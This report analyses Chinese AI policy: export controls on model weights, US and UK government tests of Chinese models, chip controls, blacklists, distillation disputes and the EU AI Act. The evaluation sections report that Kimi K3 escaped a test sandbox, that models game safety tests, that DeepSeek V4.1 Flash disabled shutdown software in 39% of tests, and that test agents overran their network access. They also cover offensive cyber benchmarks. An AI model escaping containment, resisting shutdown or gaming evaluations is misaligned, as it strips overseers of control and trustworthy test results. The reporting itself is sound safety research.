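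The text of the controls also suggests that Beijing does not intend to end open-weight releases now. MOFCOM chose to include automatic licences and an exemption for published technology. In answers to journalists reprinted by IT之家, it also promised to remove outdated technology from the catalogue. If it keeps that promise, the size threshold should rise as models grow. The newsletter AI Safety in China concluded in the headline of its October analysis that the controls were "not the end of open weight". Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply of open models without doing so now.

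That power could be valuable in disputes with other governments. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) interprets the October measures as a search for new sources of leverage now that other countries are trying to reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. AI models would give Beijing less leverage than rare earths do, because a factory eventually runs out of rare earths, while a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can use it indefinitely. Beijing could deny foreigners only newer versions, which would matter more as the old ones became outdated.

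Colville notes that China disrupted the world's supply of rare earths in 2025 without announcing a ban, by processing ordinary export licences slowly. He knows of no case in which China used automatic licences this way, and he thinks the priority for AI is monitoring. Still, MOFCOM would decide how quickly to issue an automatic licence, and it could move a technology from the restricted list to the prohibited one.

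Present evidence suggests that the state is holding its power over model exports in reserve. That interpretation would become doubtful if MOFCOM removed the automatic licence for open releases from the final catalogue, or if a company launched a large model, promised to publish its weights and then waited months for permission.

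## American and British government tests of Chinese models

Foreign governments have no say in China's filing tests or export licences, but they can test any publicly downloadable model without permission. CAISI, the American testing body, has published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai since September 2025. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in July 2026, and the two bodies tested Kimi K3 together that month. Most of their estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones.

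### Testing without the developer's help

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in the most detail. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, so Z.ai could not see the questions or adjust the model during the test. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings and used a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. It also repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching scores, which made a mistake in CAISI's set-up unlikely.

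CAISI then ran sets of tasks ranging from school mathematics contests to exploiting known flaws in browser software. For tasks that take many steps, it ran the models in a simple agent program that let them use tools, and it limited their tokens. Developers may have trained their models on the answers to public benchmarks, so CAISI keeps some of its own tests private. In one of these, PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and CAISI counts how many hidden checks the new version passes.

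To combine the scores, CAISI uses the same method as Epoch AI's index, item response theory, but without a separate slope for each benchmark. It then rescales capability so that an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a gap of 460 points:

odds ratio = 10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 14 times in 15 on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time. Both institutes express a lag in months by finding an older American model that did about equally well and counting the time between its release and the Chinese model's.

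If a developer has not published the weights, an institute can still buy access like any other customer. But it must then send its questions to servers it does not control, and it may be testing the developer's filters as well as the model.

### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI's first report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

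In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It scored 40.0 on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, against 73.5 for GPT-5, but beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93.1 to 91.8. CAISI also found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so a tester using only English could easily have underestimated the censorship.

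CAISI's April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4-Pro shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4-Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The gap was wider on PortBench, where they scored 44% and 78%, and on a largely private test of abstract reasoning, where they scored 46% and 79%. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen them based on DeepSeek's results.

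GLM-5.2 did somewhat better two months later. CAISI found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capability similar to that of the four-month-old Opus 4.6. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 on PortBench, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 80.1 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 scored above 95 on all the contest mathematics tests, within a few points of the American models, so those tests were too easy to separate the leading models.

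### UK AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

The British institute tested only cyber capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that usually need more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

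The institute also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking.

UK AISI concluded that these open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It had more confidence in the results from the short tasks than in those from the network simulation, because it had fewer simulations and could not tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or planning ability. It also warned that open models might not match the large jump in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

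The models also differed greatly in price. One full run of the network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so one attempt with Opus cost as much as about 70 with V4-Pro. That may matter to an attacker who needs only one success, although more attempts would not help if V4-Pro always failed at the same step.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

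On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They found K3 stronger than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | – |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target program | 0 of 41 tasks | – | 20 of 41 on average |
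| "The Last Ones", average step reached | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working attack. K3 never reached the most serious result, which is running code of its own choosing. It did complete the whole network simulation in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

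K3 can therefore sometimes attack a small, badly defended network by itself once someone gives it access. The simulation is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers ensured that a route existed. The institutes' estimate of K3's overall cyber capability was also less precise than their estimates for other models, because it came from ExploitBench alone.

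In this and several other evaluations, UK AISI and CAISI found that Chinese models' safeguards did little to prevent misuse, although CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was better protected in some respects than other Chinese open models. Kimi K3 escaped its isolated environment in a separate test. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the American company Frontier Security ran that test using free software from UK AISI. The British government did not run it, though *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) could give that impression.

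Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reported in October that CAISI had also examined Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind on its own cyber index, so the four-month estimate could easily be off by two or three months.

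### What an outside test cannot reach

A model's weights do not include a list of its training data. CAISI therefore cannot tell from GLM-5.2's weights whether Z.ai obtained people's consent to use their personal information, or how much the model learned from American models' outputs. A model's behaviour can provide clues. Reuters reported that the research company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being told not to. This suggests that its training data included that code.

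Foreign institutes also cannot test models that Chinese companies do not release, or watch how employees use them. CAISI would not have known about Alibaba's month of automated research with Qwen3.8-Max if Alibaba had not described it. The published lag therefore covers only models that outsiders could test, and the gap between the best models inside the two countries' laboratories could be smaller or larger.

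The developers also publish few results from their own safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies, from 2021 to mid-September 2026. It found results for 31 releases, only 9 of which had them by launch day, according to the news site Arab48. SemiAnalysis counted only specific findings, not general statements that a company had tested its model, and warned that a missing result does not prove that no test took place.

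In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville found some technical papers describing agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and in some cases crashed a company's internal systems. None described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming another organisation's systems. A foreign institute cannot check whether that record is complete.

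### How reliable are the comparisons?

A model's score depends partly on how the tester runs the test. CAISI reported that scores on its mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt recommended by Z.ai. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public software engineering test, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of different instructions, agent programs and token budgets. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24 in the joint assessment two weeks later. This difference is much smaller than the gap to the leading American models, but a difference of this size could change the order of two similar Chinese models.

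Testing every model with the same agent program makes the comparison fairer, but may not show any model's best performance. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A criminal group that spent months adapting GLM-5.2 to hacking might get better results from it than either institute did.

For its capability tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used versions of the American models without the outer filters that block dangerous requests from ordinary customers. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but it makes the American models look more useful to an attacker than the versions on sale. The Chinese models needed no such adjustment, because anyone who runs the weights themselves can leave the filters out. A good safeguard score for GLM-5.2 would also be weak evidence of how a copy retrained by a user would behave.

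Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never doing this to doing it nearly as often as American ones. This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of skill, because a model that suspects a test may act more cautiously but cannot solve problems beyond its ability.

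#### The politics of CAISI's reports

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its 2025 DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. With that mandate, CAISI has an incentive to find Chinese models weak, and Congress has one to find them dangerous. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the spread of Chinese models to the spread of Huawei's network equipment and warned that ordinary evaluations might miss some of the models' behaviour.

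Chinese critics object to the purpose of such work more than to particular scores. In September 2026, the editors of the Chinese magazine 文化纵横 published a translated report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argued that the report's "security threats" ultimately served to lobby for holding China back. Chinese state media also prefer a different measure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, a figure Bloomberg Intelligence took from a single benchmark.

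The objection is a fair criticism of Lutnick's announcement but a less fair one of the tests. CAISI has published results favorable to Chinese developers, including that V4-Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI, which does not describe the models as an adversary's, found the same four-month lag in cyber capabilities for GLM-5.2 on its short tasks. The agreement between the two institutes is good evidence, though not fully independent, since they work together and CAISI uses UK AISI's software.

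#### Do other testers agree?

Chinese testers have mostly examined safety rather than how far Chinese models trail the American frontier, so their results can't be used to check the lag figures. They confirm that Chinese models have safety problems. Concordia AI reported rising risk indices in 2026, and CAICT rated nine of 15 Chinese models medium risk in 2025, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

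In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after being warned of imminent shutdown, but in 2% when explicitly instructed to allow it. Fangcun also found the model safer than earlier versions in several respects. It tested the model through DeepSeek's public service, without special access, which put it in much the same position as a foreign institute.

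Private tests of cyber capability had more mixed results. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Anthropic reported a much smaller gap, with GLM-5.3 producing working attacks in 12% of attempts and its own Mythos in 14%. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and competes with Z.ai, so it has reasons to stress the danger of open models, but a company would not normally exaggerate how close a rival had come.

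The clearest disagreement comes from A Security, an Israeli company that tested how well models find flaws planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%. Each test site had 14 flaws, so the difference is about one flaw per site. The company tested no Anthropic model, and it ran every model inside its own four-agent system, which may have contributed to the results. Still, the test suggests that the lag the institutes found may not apply to every cyber task. Finding a flaw in a small website is easier than taking control of a modern browser, and on easier tasks an older or cheaper model may be just as good.

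### Results after release

CAISI cannot download a model's weights until the developer publishes them, and it then needs time to run and check the tests. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release (CAISI, 2026). It published its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after that model's release. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release. That would help American companies decide whether to use a model, but people could already have copied it thousands of times by then.

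The developer cannot recall the model after a bad result at that stage. UK AISI points out that the developer has also permanently lost the ability to monitor its use or ban people who misuse it.

Test results are still useful when they come late. If open models reach today's closed capabilities in four to seven months, defenders who can use the best closed models have about that long to find and fix weaknesses. UK AISI calls this period preparation time, and its tests help estimate how much of it is left.

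### Access before release

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given a foreign institute access to a model before launch. The Kimi K3 test came closest. UK AISI and CAISI published their results after Moonshot had launched the model, but four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. The institutes do not explain how they obtained access, and mention only that the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Moonshot went ahead and published the weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests, but there is no public sign that a foreign government took part.

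Early access would mainly give testers time before Moonshot publishes a model's weights. It would not necessarily allow a deeper technical examination, since an institute can already use published weights to study and modify a model in ways that a closed developer's ordinary service does not permit. Testers could report a weakness for Moonshot to repair, test the repair and advise against publication. The company could also share its own test results and describe its training data. None of this would delay a dangerous release unless the company had agreed to act on the findings.

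Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer for testing while the department that runs CAISI calls their products adversary AI. UK AISI might be easier for them to accept, though it works closely with CAISI. Under China's draft export rules, sending an institute the unpublished weights of a very large model could require a licence, while letting it use the model on servers in China would not. Remote testing is therefore legally easier, but the developer could record the institute's private questions and train its next model on them.

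## The reach of American and European law

American and British testers can show that a Chinese model is dangerous, but they cannot make its developer act. American and European law has more force. American export law binds the companies that sell and host advanced chips, so it reaches Chinese developers through their suppliers. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, but the EU would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office there.

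### American chip controls

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, tightened them a year later. It said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the aim of that round more broadly, as delaying China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry.

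A seller needs a licence to send a controlled chip to China, or to a company anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The controls can also cover chips made abroad with American technology. In May 2025 BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A Chinese company that trains models on Ascend chips at home has little reason to fear a penalty, but a data centre using them in another country might have reason to, because it also needs American suppliers.

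#### H200 licences for Chinese buyers

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip now two generations behind the company's best. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such applications and began considering each one separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China may not exceed half of what the manufacturer sells to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and buyers must screen their own customers. The US government also takes 25% of the revenue.

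Nvidia and AMD asked to sell China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved just over 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Tencent, Baidu and the car maker BYD were approved for all the chips they had requested, while Alibaba was approved for 75,000 of about 950,000. ByteDance had approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips and a similar number from AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

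Few of these chips reached mainland China. None had arrived by May, and in July the head of BIS told Congress that shipments had begun but were very small, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Beijing, which prefers companies to buy domestic chips, was also limiting imports. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips to China without giving a reason.

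Reuters reported that another 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, a rough guess, the chips would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter to October, and much less in the quarter before. Unless Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales, the number waiting was probably far smaller.

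Even 10,000 H200s would matter to a single developer. Each can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If a training run used 40% of that capacity for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total would be:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Qwen3-Max. To reach that figure, a company would have to devote every chip to one run, which it might not want to do while serving customers. Still, the licences were large enough to affect frontier training.

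The screening of buyers also had weaknesses. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that The New York Times visited the address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building. Company records linked the owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front, though nobody has shown where its chips were meant to go.

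### Chips in third countries

A Chinese company can get around a rule based on where chips are shipped in three general ways. It can rent chips in another company's data centre abroad, obtain them through an intermediary in a third country, or design its own and have a foreign factory make them. Renting appeared to be legal for years because BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service, not an export. Alibaba could not buy the best Nvidia chips, but it could apparently pay a Malaysian company for time on them.

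National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Smuggling also continued. American prosecutors broke up a $160 million network in December 2025 and announced a case involving $2.5 billion of chips in March 2026.

On 19 November 2026 BIS introduced a rule against all three routes. It applies to suppliers and data centres anywhere outside the United States. For example, a company that wants to sell Nvidia chips to a data centre in Japan must first find out who will rent them. It needs a licence if it knows, or has strong reason to believe, that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China will have access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" at that data centre. The same limit covers companies from Macau and about 20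 other countries under American arms embargoes, and BIS counts all these companies' access together.

This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,832. The limit in chips is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

At 40% utilisation, 758 H200s would deliver just under 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A developer could train a model like Kimi K2.5 on them in about seven months, if no other Chinese customer needed them. The limit would allow some serious work, but it is too low for a company trying to replace its flagship model every few months. Splitting a training run between sites would not avoid the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work.

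If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, or can't, the seller is presumed to have guilty knowledge. After the sale, the Japanese data centre itself needs a licence if it rents the chips to Tencent above the limit. The law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies, so it still applies when a foreign intermediary is hired to do the training.

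To prevent diversion, BIS now requires a licence for almost all shipments of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient is American and the supplier reports each sale. It has similar requirements for the United Arab Emirates, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Foreign chip factories also have fewer ways to treat a Chinese company's design as uncontrolled. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting their exports to the United States.

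#### Weak points in the new rule

The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it thought it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke that rule to report themselves, including any that relied on its earlier advice.

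The text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. It also exempts chips that only run commercial recommendation systems. Under this exemption, ByteDance could rent chips to choose videos for TikTok users but not to train Doubao, because the exemption excludes anything that generates new content. A supplier might struggle to check from outside which kind of work a rented chip was doing.

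It is too early to measure the effect. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS will decide applications case by case, so it could approve many of them. Thorough enforcement could seriously hurt Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*.

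Beijing calls the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of US law outside US territory (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The rule does apply outside US territory, since it can require a Malaysian company to ask Washington for permission before it serves a customer in Shanghai. The United States answers that a chip rented abroad trains a model just as well as one in Shanghai, so controlling shipments alone achieves little.

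#### How much computing power China has lost

The United States has between seven and sixteen times China's AI computing power, but there is no good estimate of how much of that lead comes from American controls. The United States would probably have been ahead without them, because American companies spend more and Nvidia's chips are better than Huawei's. Beijing's import limits have also reduced China's supply.

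The best evidence that the controls hurt is that Chinese officials, who want companies to use domestic chips, prepared to allow limited H200 purchases in July 2026, after Washington relaxed the controls. The purchases were meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*. There would have been no bottleneck if Huawei could have supplied enough good chips. Still, Chinese developers trained Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 under these controls, so the shortage has not kept them more than about half a year behind the frontier.

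### Blacklists

The United States keeps several lists of foreign companies, and news reports often confuse them. Two matter most for Chinese AI.

| List | AI companies and laboratories on it | What a listing forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce Department) | Z.ai, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Huawei, SenseTime, iFlytek, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex | Supplying the company with American technology without a licence |
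| Chinese military companies, or 1260H list (Pentagon) | Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | Pentagon contracts with the company and, from 2027, purchases of its products through third parties |

A company on the Entity List can still sell to Americans. The US Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, saying that it had helped China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The company released GLM-5.2 seventeen months after the listing, and Amazon offers its models to American customers. Sales of advanced chips to any Chinese company already needed a licence, so the listing mainly extended that requirement to ordinary American goods and software. It may also have frightened off some investors and partners, but that is harder to measure.

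DeepSeek is not on the Entity List, although an interagency panel approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese firms. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. DeepSeek's absence from the list therefore doesn't mean that American officials have cleared the company.

The Pentagon's list has even less direct effect on AI developers. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent in 2026, more than a year after the Pentagon listed the company. Alibaba joined the list in June 2026 and sued, denying military ties. In October a judge blocked a related ban on Pentagon business with firms that share lobbyists with Alibaba, but Alibaba remains on the list while the case continues, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China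 blacklist*.

On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, on the Entity List, along with the cloud company Megaspeed and five others in South-East Asia. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security saw a "significant risk" that they would divert chips. It did not describe any violation by Apex, and Alibaba says there was none (Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*). American law allows a listing based on risk, so officials can act before chips are diverted, but a company can also lose its suppliers without seeing the evidence against it.

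The Megaspeed case shows how slow BIS can be to add a company to the list. American investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but BIS took another 17 months to list it. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, noticed that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods containing American technology. But BIS says its other rules already make any sale of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed illegal.

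### Distillation

American developers accuse Chinese ones of getting around the shortage of computing power by training on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Companies commonly use distillation to make small versions of their own large models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service, often through false accounts, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

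OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, it added that people linked to DeepSeek had developed ways to evade its access restrictions, including routing requests through third parties. Later that month, Anthropic published the most detailed accusation, saying that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

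| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | What they were mainly used to copy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and tool use |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming and computer use |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and politically safe answers to sensitive questions |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details in the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also said MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. The account is specific enough to be plausible, but Anthropic did not publish the logs, and no independent body has confirmed the numbers. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and supports tighter chip controls.

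If the numbers are right, the benefit would differ greatly between companies. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to train one Qwen model. That is too little to replace a model's basic training, but it can be valuable in post-training, where good examples matter more than volume. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason. The exchanges attributed to Moonshot are four times that number, while those attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of it. The public evidence of a large benefit is therefore much stronger for Moonshot and MiniMax than for DeepSeek, the company that American politicians mention most.

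DeepSeek answered the earlier accusation in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, saying that the web pages used to train V3 included text written by OpenAI's models but that it had not added such text deliberately. This explanation is reasonable for any model trained on recent web data, but it does not address the use of false accounts. The American companies are also in an awkward position to complain, since authors and publishers have sued both OpenAI and Anthropic for training on their work without permission.

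In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told federal agencies that organisations based mainly in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American companies and to look for ways to hold those responsible to account. Beijing rejected the accusation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also formed a coalition against distillation. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) reports that Joe Khawam, a lawyer, has proposed sanctions that would start with the Entity List and could end with frozen assets.

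Sanctions would require proof that a Chinese developer trained its model on Claude's outputs. That is hard to get, because a model's weights don't record its training data and the developer may have used Claude through a reseller. For now, the main defence is closing suspicious accounts, which requires no new law but only slows a company that can open thousands more.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges. Its reach does not depend on chips or accounts. Offering a model to Europeans through an API counts, as does posting its weights on a public site for download, according to guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. Moonshot therefore comes under the Act when it releases a Kimi model worldwide, even if it has no employees in Europe.

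Before offering a model in the EU, a provider from outside it must appoint an authorised representative there by written mandate. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years, gives them to the Commission on request and must end the mandate if the provider breaks the rules. Regulators can contact the representative, but it does not pay the provider's fines.

The other duties depend on how the company releases the model and how risky it is.

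| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testing for and reducing severe risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a model must have downloadable weights and a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require large users to make a separate agreement. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro has such a condition, so the model would probably not qualify, even if it were small enough to fall outside the rules on systemic risk.

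#### The 10²⁵ threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Alibaba's model with 95 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 36 trillion tokens:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁵ = 2

The model would be at twice the European threshold but well below California's. Qwen3-Max, at an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, is also above the European threshold, while Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 are below it. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, passes the European threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, so European law probably covers most of the largest Chinese models of 2026.

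The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the category unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities. Chinese developers whose models are covered by these rules have a legal duty to test for severe risks and reduce them, which Chinese law does not yet require. This duty applies even if they publish the model's weights.

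#### Enforcement against a company in China

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The first list of signatories, released that August, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral, but no Chinese company. It is unconfirmed whether any Chinese company has signed since. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and has to show compliance some other way.

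The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can request documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It is not publicly known whether any Chinese provider received one of the information requests the Commission sent that month. The Commission can fine a company solely for ignoring such a request or answering it falsely.

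Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Tencent's September-quarter revenue annualizes to about 829 billion yuan, which would make its maximum fine about 25 billion yuan, or $3.7 billion. For a start-up with annual revenue below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

A Commission fine is harder to collect than to impose. National courts in the EU can enforce it against property there, including bank accounts, subsidiaries and perhaps money that European customers owe, but Chinese courts are very unlikely to enforce it. ByteDance has large European operations through TikTok, which the Irish privacy regulator fined €530 million in 2025 over transfers of user data to China. Alibaba has European cloud customers and data centres. A start-up that only publishes model weights may have nothing in Europe to seize.

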